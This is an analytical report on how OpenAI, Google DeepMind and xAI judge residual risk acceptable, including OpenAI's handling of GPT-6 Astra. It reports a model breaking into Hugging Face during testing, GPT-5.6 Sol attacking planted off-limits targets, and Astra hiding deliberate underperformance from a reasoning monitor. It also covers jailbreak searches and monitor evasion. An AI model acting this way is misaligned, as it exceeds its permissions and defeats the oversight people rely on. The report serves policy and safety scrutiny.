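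The measures replaced a simpler test from the previous version of the framework, published in 2023, under which OpenAI planned to rerun its dangerous-capability tests on the model with safeguards switched on. It now calls this approach flawed. A safeguarded model will usually refuse a direct request for help with a weapon, so it would score badly on the test and look safe even if a jailbreak could get around the refusal.

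OpenAI can show that its safeguards are sufficient by establishing one or more claims about every plausible known route to severe harm. There are three claims about malicious users:

- **Robustness:** users can't get the dangerous help, for example because the model refuses and resists jailbreaks.
- **Usage monitoring:** if the model does help, OpenAI detects and stops the user before the harm reaches an unacceptable scale.
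- **Trust-based access:** the people who get access won't use the model to cause severe harm.

Five more claims concern a misaligned model, meaning one that might cause harm on its own. OpenAI can argue that the model can't act autonomously, that it reliably applies human values, or that it reliably follows instructions that rule out the harm. OpenAI can also argue that people and other AI systems would catch a harmful action in time, or that the model lacks the access needed to carry one out.

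Like the standard they are meant to support, several of these claims leave someone to decide what is acceptable or sufficient. Monitoring has to work within "an acceptable time frame", and a model with good values can show only "sufficiently minimal" signs of deception.

OpenAI puts its case in a Safeguards Report, an internal document that matches each route to harm with safeguards, describes how well they work, assesses the residual risk and notes any important limitations. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, reviews the report and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. It also considers how much risk other companies' models already pose. The group can reach three findings:

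1. It is confident that the safeguards sufficiently minimize the risk, and recommends deployment.
2. It needs more tests of the safeguards before it can decide.
3. The safeguards are not sufficient, and it recommends better ones or different conditions for the deployment.

None of the group's three findings is a refusal to deploy the model at all, which is the last resort in the Seoul commitments. Asking for better safeguards indefinitely would have the same effect, though. The framework covers the period after release only briefly. If OpenAI finds reasonable evidence that a safeguard isn't working as expected, it will check the evidence and review whether its safeguards are still sufficient. The framework doesn't specify how badly a safeguard must fail before OpenAI restricts or withdraws the model.

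### The missing level of assurance

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimizing a risk means in practice. Version 2 of the framework does describe more of the process. The ailabwatch post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls it clearly better than the old version and more sensible about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the post also says that OpenAI doesn't specify what level of assurance would be enough, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment".

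As noted in the blog, sufficiently minimizing the risk would be the right requirement for any dangerous capability. The phrase is therefore compatible with both a strict standard and a loose one. Two executives could agree to it even if one would accept a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and the other only 1 in a million.

One claim can be enough for each route to harm, so the strength of OpenAI's case may depend on which claim it picks. The main concern of the blog ailabwatch was misalignment, where OpenAI suggests testing a model's behavior and looking for problems in how people have used earlier models. The blog argued that behavioral tests can't provide strong evidence that a model isn't deceiving its developers, because the model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occur during testing.

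The capability thresholds are also vague in places. In biology, ailabwatch couldn't tell whether High means that a model enables 0.01 percent of novices to create a threat or all of them. OpenAI has partly fixed this in practice by publishing test scores it treats as signs of High capability, based on how well human experts do. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives these as 31 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, 54 percent on one about laboratory protocols, 80 percent on one about practical knowledge and 36.4 percent on another troubleshooting test. Astra passed three of the four once OpenAI counted its refusals as correct answers, and OpenAI treated it as High.

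The system card reports many results for Astra's safeguards but gives no comparable thresholds for how effective they had to be. Such thresholds would be difficult to set, but so were the scores for Critical biology. OpenAI still published preliminary scores after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

### GPT-6 Astra

The events that led OpenAI to pause some of its training in 2026 began in July, when a different, unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI wasn't monitoring the model. According to Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI later said it believed the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the break-in, but it hadn't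 been using all of them in its own research.

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that Astra had Critical cyber capability. OpenAI had concluded this the night before, from a few days of test results and experts' views. It introduced stricter security and monitoring for Astra, and paused internal activities that didn't yet meet the new requirements. Three days later, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026), OpenAI said it would eventually release the model. It was still testing the safeguards then.

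OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, describes several pauses, most of them in reinforcement learning (RL), a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra was Critical and gave an update on the pauses. It released the model two days later.

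| What OpenAI paused | When | What had to happen before it resumed |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models in research clusters, where they could run code or use tools with internet access | Immediately after the Hugging Face incident | OpenAI reviewed each workload separately and added controls where necessary |
| RL training on the latest models intended for release, including some for Astra | For two weeks after the incident | OpenAI strengthened and attacked its research environments, and expanded monitoring |
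| Astra activities that didn't meet the new security requirements | From August 7. Many were still paused on August 18 | Each activity had to meet the requirements |
| The largest planned RL run, for a future version of Astra | Until August 28 | OpenAI put new safety and security requirements in place |
| Some small experimental training runs | Still on hold on September 1 | OpenAI gave no condition |

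OpenAI's accounts of why it paused training differ slightly. On August 18, it said it was slowing down because of both the Hugging Face incident and the early evidence about Astra. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) quotes the company saying the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". On September 1, OpenAI said the two-week pause followed the incident and served to harden its training infrastructure. The pause on noncompliant Astra work is easier to attribute to the framework, since OpenAI announced it together with the possible Critical rating.

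### Did OpenAI follow the halt rule?

According to Fortune, the framework committed OpenAI to pausing development at Critical while it worked out further safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a milder requirement, that OpenAI slow down until it had the right safeguards. OpenAI's actions were closer to Axios' description. It never announced a complete halt to Astra's development, and some Astra training and testing that met the new requirements continued in mid-August.

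OpenAI could defend this by arguing that the halt applies to a model that has reached Critical, and until September 1 the company had said only that Astra might have. It could also argue that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" a Critical standard. The framework doesn't require the company to publish the standard, so OpenAI might have met this condition by writing its stricter requirements in August. OpenAI didn't mention the halt rule in its August and September posts, so it's unclear whether it relied on either argument.

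If the halt applies only once OpenAI is sure that a model is Critical, the company can keep training the model during the weeks when it knows least about what the model can do. To its credit, OpenAI tightened its security before it was certain. But it confirmed that Astra was Critical in the same post where it declared the safeguards sufficient for release, so on this reading there was never a period when the halt applied.

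The second defense depends on whether OpenAI's August requirements amounted to a Critical standard. OpenAI hasn't published a document with that name. The closest is the section of *Path to Astra* on the safeguards required for Critical cyber capability. These safeguards must "robustly prevent" malicious people from using Astra to develop exploits for unknown flaws in well-protected critical systems, or to carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets. The model must also meet "a very high standard" of alignment, and a second layer of defense must rapidly detect and contain any misaligned actions that could cause significant harm.

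These safeguard goals show which dangers OpenAI thinks it has to cover. But an outsider couldn't use them to show that a model falls short, because they don't include a measure of robustness or alignment. They also apply only to cybersecurity. The Critical levels for biology and self-improvement still have the original placeholder.

OpenAI was more specific about security inside the company. It required stronger isolation for software that runs code written by a model, and network controls designed to keep a single compromised system from giving a model internet access. It also required monitoring whenever Astra used tools, which adds roughly 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

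OpenAI also set time limits for responding to a problem. It aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system flagging concerning activity. If the alert has the highest priority, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. A dangerous action could therefore continue for about an hour after the system first detected it. In OpenAI's tests, Astra needed up to 12 hours to break into a well-protected operating system, so a response within an hour might interrupt such an attack, but it would be too slow if the model already had a working exploit.

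These limits are the closest OpenAI has come to publishing an efficacy threshold for a Critical model. But they apply to its internal research, and the company doesn't explain why an hour is enough.

### The evidence for resuming and releasing

On August 18, OpenAI said it was holding back its largest RL run while it did smaller-scale training, tested its safeguards and gathered more evidence of alignment. It restarted the run ten days later, saying only that the new safety and security requirements were in place. It didn't publish the alignment results that had persuaded it, or say beforehand how good they needed to be. Much of the evidence it released in September was about the finished Astra, while the run was meant to train a later version.

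OpenAI provided far more evidence for the release. The system card includes a public summary of the Safeguards Report, with details that could help attackers left out. According to the summary, the full report informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision that the safeguards were sufficient. The evidence corresponds fairly well to the framework's claims.

**Robustness.** Astra refused 91.5 percent of a set of cyber jailbreaks, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model. This test covered the model alone, without the classifiers that OpenAI adds to its products. OpenAI also searched for new jailbreaks automatically, using about 200,000 GPU-hours in one part of the search. It found some that got Astra to help develop exploits, and took measures against them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

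OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this type, and it aims to make an attacker spend "considerable time and effort" finding one. This describes what OpenAI means by "sufficiently minimized" more clearly than anything in the framework, because OpenAI admits that the safeguards can fail and relies on the effort needed to defeat them. It would become a usable criterion if OpenAI specified how much time and effort, and for which attackers. A criminal group and a state intelligence agency have very different budgets, and OpenAI's threat model includes well-resourced attackers.

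OpenAI based access to advanced cybersecurity work on trust, limiting it at first to a small group of testers and planning to add more defenders through a program called Daybreak Blue. Astra completed 2.4 percent of tasks that involved writing an exploit to demonstrate a flaw with the ordinary safeguards, and 92 percent with Daybreak Blue access. The tests show that the restrictions work on ordinary requests, which is easier than stopping someone who is trying to get around them.

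**Alignment.** OpenAI designed a test based on the Hugging Face incident. It gave models extremely hard hacking problems and planted easier but off-limits targets in the surrounding infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol mounted substantial attacks on these targets in 55.4 percent of cases, and Astra in none. In another test, models ran into a restriction, such as an access error, during ordinary office work. Astra looked for a way around it 19 percent of the time, compared with 64 percent for Sol. OpenAI acknowledges that these results don't establish how Astra would behave in other settings.

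The evidence was least favorable on oversight. OpenAI's monitors read a model's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the release, reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. When OpenAI told Astra to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and hide the fact, a monitor that read only its reasoning caught it less than 11 percent of the time. The same monitor caught Sol almost every time. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't reliably catch Astra if the model tried to underperform secretly.

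Astra did this because OpenAI told it to, and OpenAI found it less likely than Sol to break rules of its own accord. Monitors that could also see Astra's actions did much better in some tests and caught every attack on the planted targets. But the finding weakens more than one part of the case, because a model that can hide its abilities could also distort the capability tests that OpenAI uses to choose its safeguards.

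The UK AI Security Institute also found that Astra had abilities that could help it evade monitoring. The institute had little time and couldn't complete its tests of the model as an agent, so it drew no conclusion about how well monitoring works overall. The framework calls for outside testing only when OpenAI thinks a deployment warrants it and testers are available, so it doesn't settle whether OpenAI should wait for such tests to finish.

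OpenAI disclosed several other limits. Its monitor for misaligned behavior runs alongside Astra, so Astra may do something harmful before the monitor intervenes. OpenAI doesn't run this monitor in one developer interface, because Astra can't reason and use tools there at the same time. In another, some requests arrive without enough context for the system to pause a conversation automatically.

### How much risk remained?

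The framework requires the Safeguards Report to assess the residual risk. The public summary states that the safeguards are sufficient and lists known weaknesses, but it doesn't give an overall rating of the residual risk, either as a probability or as a phrase like Anthropic's "very low". Astra was better protected than GPT-5.6 Sol on most of the published tests, but it was also much better at hacking. The residual risk can increase even when safeguards improve, if the capability grows faster.

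The security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of 226 problems involving real software and hardware, up from 34 for Sol, but didn't succeed against any fully hardened target. OpenAI's own experts, however, saw Astra break into a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. OpenAI judged that this was enough for a Critical rating, even though the threshold refers to "many" critical systems. This was a cautious reading of a vague threshold, and OpenAI had an incentive to read it the other way, because a High rating would have spared it the stricter rules on development.

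The summary is more specific about what OpenAI was trying to prevent, including an exploit that spreads by itself through widely used software, disruption of critical infrastructure, and an intrusion into the international financial system with "multibillion-dollar consequences". The last could fall well short of the framework's threshold for severe harm, which is hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI may therefore have planned for smaller disasters than its framework required, but it doesn't say how likely any of the scenarios remained.

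Some secrecy is reasonable, because details of how a filter works could help someone defeat it. The reason for keeping efficacy thresholds secret is less obvious. OpenAI already publishes how often Astra refuses various kinds of attack, and an attacker would learn little more from the score OpenAI required. Publishing the thresholds would let outsiders judge whether the company had set a demanding standard and whether Astra had met it.

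### The revision that didn't come first

OpenAI had expected to update the framework before it had a Critical model. On August 18, it promised to "evolve" the framework and said it needed an approach that went beyond the current version. When OpenAI confirmed Astra's rating two weeks later, *Path to Astra* still linked to the April 2025 announcement. OpenAI released Astra under the old text, 27 days after first saying the model might be Critical.

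OpenAI had not promised a revision, and it did strengthen its safeguards before the release. But a revision would have forced it to write down a Critical standard before judging Astra against it. Instead, OpenAI was developing its requirements, training the model and preparing the launch in the same few weeks. It had a commercial reason to conclude that whatever safeguards it had built by September were enough.

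*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July, weeks before the Critical finding, OpenAI had disbanded the preparedness team responsible for this work. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains.

OpenAI expects to relax some of Astra's safeguards. Before the launch, it wrote that they would cause more friction than it ultimately intended and that it would keep adjusting them to reduce unnecessary interruptions. It plans to give defenders more access as its safeguards become more precise and it gets better at verifying users. The framework requires a new review if a significant change in how OpenAI deploys a model means the existing Safeguards Report no longer reasonably applies. That review would again use the "sufficiently minimize" standard, which is no more specific about removing a safeguard than about the original release.

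OpenAI's *Safety* newsroom listed no new Preparedness Framework from October 7 to November 9, though it did list the introduction of GPT-6 Cyber, a model for cybersecurity work. On November 18, OpenAI published *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes its safeguards from research to release, including sandboxing, alignment tests and monitoring.

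## How does Google DeepMind decide that residual risk is acceptable?

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, works under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which makes accepting a risk a separate step. Google assesses what a model could do without safeguards, adds safeguards, assesses the risk that remains, and then makes a "risk acceptance determination". The framework has a rule for this last step in each of four cases. In one, the model passes because it isn't capable enough to be dangerous. In the other three, the decision depends largely on whether the residual risk is at "an acceptable level", which Google doesn't define.

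This is version 3.1, dated April 17, 2026. It was still the latest version listed on Google DeepMind's website in July.

### Critical and Tracked Capability Levels

A Critical Capability Level, or CCL, is the level of ability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a CCL, Google identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could lead to such harm, and then the smallest set of abilities the model would need to do so.

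Version 3.1 added Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs), which are lower thresholds for harm that is "significant" but not severe. Google has one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons and one for models that might escape human control, but none yet for cyberattacks or manipulation. In the table, ML R&D stands for machine learning research and development.

| Level | What the model does | Recommended security |
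|---|---|---|
| **CBRN uplift (TCL)** | Helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to create a material risk of significant harm | None given |
| **CBRN uplift 1 (CCL)** | Helps the same attackers enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| **Cyber uplift 1 (CCL)** | Helps with high-impact cyberattacks enough to increase expected harm on a severe scale | Level 2+ |
| **Harmful manipulation 1 (CCL, exploratory)** | Systematically changes people's beliefs and behavior in high-stakes situations, with the same result | Level 2+ |
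| **Stealth and situational awareness (TCL)** | Understands its situation and gets around basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out a serious loss of human control | None given |
| **ML R&D acceleration 1 (CCL)** | Has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Level 3 |
| **ML R&D automation 1 (CCL)** | Can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at about the same cost | Level 4 |

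Google doesn't explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins, whereas OpenAI puts numbers on severe harm. In *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a member of GovAI's team, writing in a personal capacity, points out that the two CBRN levels differ only in whether they say "significant" or "severe". The difference matters because Google requires a safety case for a model at the CCL but not at the TCL. The writer welcomes the new levels as a way to manage risks before they become severe, but calls the stealth definition "notably vague" and can't tell which evaluations would show that a model had reached it.

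Google also sets an alert threshold slightly below each CCL, to warn that a model might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google analyzes the risk more closely and draws up a response plan, which usually involves more safeguards. But if Google judges that the risks are still acceptable and the model is far from the CCL, it may move the alert threshold instead. This makes sense if the original test was too easy, though Google doesn't specify what evidence it would require.

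### The four acceptance rules

**If a model reaches no capability level**, Google deems the risk acceptable for further development and release, because the model should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to serious harm. The framework requires no residual risk assessment in this case, so the decision depends entirely on the capability tests. Since cyberattacks and manipulation have no TCL, a model just below the CCL in either area passes under the same rule as a much weaker one. Google applies safeguards to models below these levels, but it doesn't have to show that the safeguards are sufficient.

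When a model reaches a misuse level for CBRN, cyber or manipulation, two conditions apply. For releases outside the company only, Google must judge that safeguards such as refusal training, monitoring and user verification have reduced the residual risk of harm to an acceptable level. For external releases, development and internal use, Google must also protect the model's weights to the recommended security level, or decide that some other level is adequate.

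When a model reaches a critical level for ML R&D, the conditions are similar to those for misuse, but Google must also find the residual risk acceptable before a "high-risk internal deployment", such as using the model to automate AI research or build the company's security infrastructure. Google considers what the model tends to do as well as what it can do. As with misuse, further development requires only adequate security, and Google has no equivalent of OpenAI's halt rule.

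When a model reaches the stealth level, the lower misalignment level, Google can accept the risk if it judges either that safeguards have made the risk of significant harm acceptable or that the model is "very unlikely" to have the propensities that would make it dangerous. Security must be adequate, but the framework recommends no particular security level.

The propensity argument would let Google proceed without showing that its safeguards could contain a misaligned model. Anthropic relied on a similar argument in its August 2026 Risk Report. The argument is legitimate because a model with no tendency to resist control might be safe even if it could resist. But models at this level can recognize details of their situation and get around basic oversight, so their awareness of being tested makes the evidence about their propensities less reliable than it would be for a weaker model.

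### Factors without weights

When Google assesses the residual risk of misuse, it may consider factors such as these:

- how well the safeguards work, including how often the model refuses and how well it resists jailbreaks
- how likely misuse is and how much harm it would do, whether the model's capabilities might improve after the assessment, and what would happen if someone got around the safeguards
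- how widely Google will release the model
- what other companies' public models can do and how well those companies protect them
- how often people have attempted this kind of misuse before, and how serious the results were

For ML R&D and misalignment, Google leaves out other companies' models and adds the model's own propensities.

Google doesn't commit to using every factor, and it may add others. It gives none of them a weight or a cut-off, such as a minimum refusal rate or a maximum number of users. The framework does indicate what would make the risk more or less acceptable under each factor. For example, a small private release counts in favor of accepting the risk, and a history of frequent misuse counts against it.

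Suppose testers get past a model's CBRN safeguards in 2 of every 100 attempts, a rival offers a similar model with weaker safeguards, and nobody has recorded an attack that used either one. The framework would allow one reviewer to approve the release because all the factors look fairly good, and another to object that a persistent attacker can make hundreds of attempts and that a new capability wouldn't have much history of misuse yet.

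Google defines its misuse CCLs by how much harm a model adds compared with a world without generative AI, but when it judges residual risk, it can compare the model with others that are already public. Google may therefore release a model that has reached a CCL because the model adds little to what attackers already have.

### "An acceptable level"

Google comes closest to a general test when it describes its review before release. It will deem safeguards adequate if the evidence suggests that they have reduced the added likelihood of harm from the release "to an acceptable level". This is circular, because Google's only explanation of what makes the remaining risk acceptable is that the safeguards have reduced it enough.

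Under the definition of a residual risk assessment in Google's glossary, the capability levels determine which levels of risk are acceptable. But a capability level describes what a model could do without safeguards, so it can't show whether the safeguards are good enough. An earlier account of the framework, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025), described safety cases as showing that risks had been reduced to "manageable levels", which also leaves open how much risk is acceptable.

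With this test, Google is trying to limit the additional likelihood of harm that a particular release would cause. This is more specific than OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize". Google could turn the test into a probability limit by defining the harm and setting a maximum probability.

Google relies on proportionality, which it calls "central" to deciding whether a safeguard has reduced the risk enough. Google says a safeguard should be in proportion to the expected impact of the risk, "thus balancing safety with innovation". It is uncontroversial that a more dangerous model should have stronger safeguards. But Google also weighs lost innovation against safety, so a safeguard that would reduce the risk might still not be worth adding.

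Google's explanations of its recommended security levels show how it decides that residual risk is acceptable. For cyberattacks, it argues that automated defenses and social adaptation could limit the damage from a stolen model, so hindering innovation with higher security is probably not justified. For manipulation, it argues that the harm would develop more slowly and that society could defend itself. Google recommends exceptional security only for a model that could automate AI research, even though this security could substantially hinder innovation.

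These considerations are reasonable, but Google's principle is looser than ALARP because it doesn't specify how a safeguard's cost must compare with its gain before Google may leave it out. It also sets no upper limit on risk. Google would bear much of the cost of a safeguard, while most of the harm from leaving it out would fall on other people.

Google defends its approach by saying that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments will often be partly subjective. It also says that suitable safeguards vary by capability, so it sets out a process for choosing and reviewing them rather than a fixed list. As with OpenAI, these are better reasons for keeping safeguards flexible than for leaving the target undefined.

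### Security levels and the open-weights exception

Google's security recommendations look more precise because they follow the RAND scale that Anthropic also uses. Google added its own Level 2+, which builds on RAND's second level with protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who don't work for a state. The extra measures may include background checks, teams dedicated to insider threats, and staff who look for intruders around the clock. Google adopts RAND's security goals but not the measures in RAND's report, which RAND says are not a compliance standard.

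A model can pass without reaching the recommended security level. Google may decide that its existing security is adequate, for example because it is at least as strong as the security on other models with similar capabilities or risks. It may also lower a recommendation if public models with similar capabilities have weaker protection, since an attacker could steal one of those instead. Google describes its recommendations as the minimum for the whole field, and thinks they would have limited use if only some companies followed them. It also says that its own security may often exceed them, but the acceptance rules don't require this.

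Google can also satisfy the security condition by judging that the benefits of releasing a model's weights outweigh the risks. It needs some exception like this to release open-weight models that have reached one of its levels, because guarding weights that anyone can download is pointless. But Google doesn't list the benefits it would count or explain how it would compare them with the risks. It also allows the exception at every level, including full automation of AI research, where it warns that unrestricted access "could be catastrophic" without an effective defense.

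Even under the exception, Google would have to find that its safeguards had made the residual risk acceptable, because publishing a model's weights is an external deployment. This should be difficult for a dangerous model because, as Google acknowledges, people who have the weights may be able to remove the safeguards. Google could still argue that similar models were already freely available, or that few people were likely to attempt the misuse. It would need to be confident in either argument, since it couldn't recall the copies if it were wrong.

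### Safety cases and decisions after release

Google requires a safety case before it externally releases a model that has reached a CCL. For the ML R&D levels, it also requires one before high-risk internal use. A model at a TCL needs a residual risk assessment but no safety case. The safety case has to show how Google has reduced severe risks to an acceptable level, so it depends on the same undefined standard. A safety case can also be flawed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, by Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues, reports substantive new concerns about one that the company had published.

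Google may skip the capability assessment for a small, private release, such as one to a few trusted testers, if "the appropriate governance function" finds that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached one of the levels. Google doesn't identify this body. The exception is cautious in that Google has to assume the model might be dangerous, but the reviewers have to judge the safeguards without a full assessment of what the model can do.

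After release, Google monitors how people use a model and looks for incidents. It "may" update its safeguards, residual risk assessment or safety case in response, and material changes to a safety case go back for review. For models at the stealth level, Google promises to assess the misalignment risk periodically. But the framework doesn't list any findings that would oblige Google to restrict or withdraw a model.

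Google reassesses the capabilities of a new version of a model only if the version has meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance, and Google believes that the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risk acceptable. The second condition works well if those reasons were specific. For example, if Google had accepted a model because it completed only 10 percent of an attack in testing, it would clearly have to reconsider when a new version completed 60 percent. It would be much harder to know which improvement should change its decision if Google had accepted the model because several factors looked favorable overall.

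The framework has no rule for ending a pause, and it gives Google several reasons to relax a safeguard. For example, Google can justify weaker protection if there is a record of little attempted misuse or if someone else has released a comparable model. Google doesn't say how it would tell whether the protection itself had kept the misuse rate low.

### Decisions on Gemini models

Google publishes its evaluation results in safety reports and summarizes them in model cards, the short documents that accompany its Gemini models. According to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, Google disclosed that Gemini 3.1 Pro had reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the CCL, and that its safeguards remained active. Under version 3.1 of the framework, a model with this result would pass because it hadn't reached any cyber CCL. Google would have to investigate further and prepare a response,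 but it wouldn't have to show that the safeguards had made the residual risk acceptable.

The reports have become broader as the models have improved. Google's approach to misalignment was still exploratory in its *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), published that November. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, has a long section on loss of control. The section assesses the model against the critical and tracked levels and sets out the key assumptions behind Google's broader assessment of the risk.

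It finds "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D". It also finds that AI is automating some parts of the research while humans remain involved. The first finding matters for acceptance because a model reaches the ML R&D acceleration level only when AI progress has substantially accelerated. If Google is right, Argon hadn't reached that level, so Google didn't need a safety case or the Level 3 security it recommends there.

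For misuse, the Argon report has separate sections on what the model can do and how well its safeguards work. Google tested whether the safeguards covered cyber and CBRN misuse, and how well they resisted jailbreaks. These tests are evidence about the first factor on Google's list, the effectiveness of safeguards. But even a very good result wouldn't settle whether the remaining risk was acceptable, because the framework doesn't set a score that safeguards must meet.

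The Argon report also addresses some of the criticism of version 3.1. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, by a GovAI team member, objected that Google didn't explain when outside experts would be involved or what they would do. The Argon report includes independent external testing for CBRN, cyberattacks and manipulation, but the framework doesn't require this testing, so Google could do less for its next model without violating it. The paper also objected that the governance section doesn't identify who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree, and suggested that Google publish assessments of overall risk similar to Anthropic's Risk Reports. Google's broader assessments of loss of control and AI research are a step in that direction.

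Google has also managed cyber risk by limiting who can use a model at first. Zorz (2026) reported in *Google says Gemini 4 Argon can find and patch critical software flaws* on October 1 that Argon went first to trusted cyber defenders, without cyber guardrails, while developers, businesses and consumers had to wait. Dragan and Popa (2026) described Google's approach to the model's safety in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* on October 13. Constantin (2026) reported in *Gemini 4 Carbon tops AI rankings, and cyber defenders get it first* that Google also gave defenders first access to Gemini 4 Carbon at the end of the month.

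A release without guardrails might be safer than one with them if it goes only to a small group of vetted users. To use invented numbers, suppose Google gives a model with guardrails to 10 million people, and one in a million of them wants to carry out a serious cyberattack. If the guardrails stop 99 percent of those 10 attackers, an average of 0.1 succeed. Now suppose Google gives the model without guardrails to 1,000 vetted defenders, of whom one in 100,000 is malicious. On average there are 0.01 attackers, so the risk is a tenth as high even if nothing stops them.

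The result depends heavily on how well Google can keep everyone else out. If there is a 10 percent chance that a criminal takes over a defender's account and succeeds, the expected number of successful attackers rises to about 0.11, slightly more than for the public release. Version 3.1 allows Google to consider all of this, but accepting both releases or rejecting both would be equally consistent with it.

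## Do other companies set a criterion, and does any give a number?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each rely on someone's judgment to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough. From August 2025 until June 2026, the framework of xAI, which makes the Grok models, gave two test scores that a model had to achieve before release, but the company has since removed both. The frameworks of Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA, as they stood in December 2025, set their standards in words rather than numbers, such as "appropriate safeguards".

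### xAI's two limits

xAI is now part of SpaceX. Chu (2026), in *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive*, reported in October 2026 that Elon Musk had merged it into SpaceX some months earlier. The unit was then using the name SpaceXAI. According to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026), Musk chose the newest name to match President Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) used it by October 12. The frameworks themselves carry the name xAI.

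In February 2025, xAI (2025) published a draft framework for future models with placeholder thresholds and planned to update it within three months. Six months later, in August, xAI (2025) published a Risk Management Framework with numerical thresholds, which xAI (2025) kept in a version dated December 30. Before deployment, the company required a system to have an answer rate of "less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" and a dishonesty rate of "less than 1 out of 2 on MASK".

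xAI's criterion for misuse in biology and chemistry was the answer rate, the share of restricted questions that a model answers when it should have declined. xAI built an internal set of benign and restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. Its framework lists the steps where it doesn't want a model to give substantial help, such as planning a weapon, getting around controls on supplies, obtaining dangerous pathogens or chemicals, and using certain laboratory methods.

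MASK, short for Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge, tests whether a model lies under pressure. Testers ask the model a question neutrally to find out what it believes, then ask again in a situation that gives it a reason to lie. They might first ask whether a medicine has side effects, then have the model answer customers for a manufacturer that wants to deny them. If the second answer contradicts the first, the model has been dishonest. Under xAI's limit, a model could lie in 49 of 100 such cases and still pass. The LessWrong post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* points out that evading or refusing doesn't count as dishonesty.

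xAI used the MASK score as its acceptance criterion for loss of control. Honesty is relevant to this, because people will find it harder to control a model that deceives them. But MASK measures lies that a tester pushes the model into, and a model that was hiding goals of its own would have a different reason to lie. xAI also warned that a model might change its behavior if it recognized a test.

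xAI's framework had no numeric limit for cyberattacks or for nuclear and radiological weapons. xAI relied on training its models to refuse to help with cyberattacks, because outside testers had found the models less capable than a human professional. It judged the nuclear and radiological risk acceptable, partly because governments tightly control the materials. It planned to add limits based on other benchmarks.

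xAI also gave itself a way around the limits it had. It wrote that the benefits it expected from some releases "may outweigh the risks identified by a particular benchmark". Its example was a model with dangerous cyber capabilities that it might release to trusted parties if the model would help defenders more than attackers. This is a reasonable case for an exception, and Google later made a similar choice with Gemini 4 Argon. But xAI didn't restrict the exception to trusted users or to cybersecurity, and it didn't explain how it would compare the benefits with a failed test.

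### What an answer rate of 5 percent allows

Suppose a model answers 5 percent of restricted questions, which is xAI's limit. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, the chance of getting at least one answer in *n* attempts would be 1 − 0.95ⁿ. That is about 51 percent for 14 attempts and 90 percent for 45, which one person could make in an afternoon. To keep the chance to 1 percent over 14 attempts, the model could answer only about 1 in 1,400 restricted questions.

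Real attempts aren't independent, so the true chance could be higher or lower. The 5 percent is an average over many questions. At one extreme, the model might always answer 5 of the 100 questions and never answer the other 95. Repeating a question would then make no difference, because the model would answer it on the first attempt or not at all.

People also learn from refusals. They can reword a question, break it into harmless-looking parts, or look for a jailbreak. If they find a jailbreak that works on most questions, their next attempts are far more likely to succeed than average. But a company that notices a string of suspicious questions can close the account after the third or fourth.

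How xAI measured the rate therefore matters a lot. The ailabwatch version of *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* says that xAI didn't specify whether the 1-in-20 limit applied with or without jailbreaks. Without them, the test would mostly show how the model treats people who ask openly. The post calls the plan ineffective even if xAI did include jailbreaks, though it says the company was on the right track.

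An answer also doesn't cause harm by itself. It might be wrong, incomplete or available in a textbook, and the person who gets it still needs materials, equipment and the skill to use them. xAI describes building a biological weapon as a cycle of design, construction and testing that an attacker may have to repeat many times. An attacker partway through this process would probably need help with several problems.

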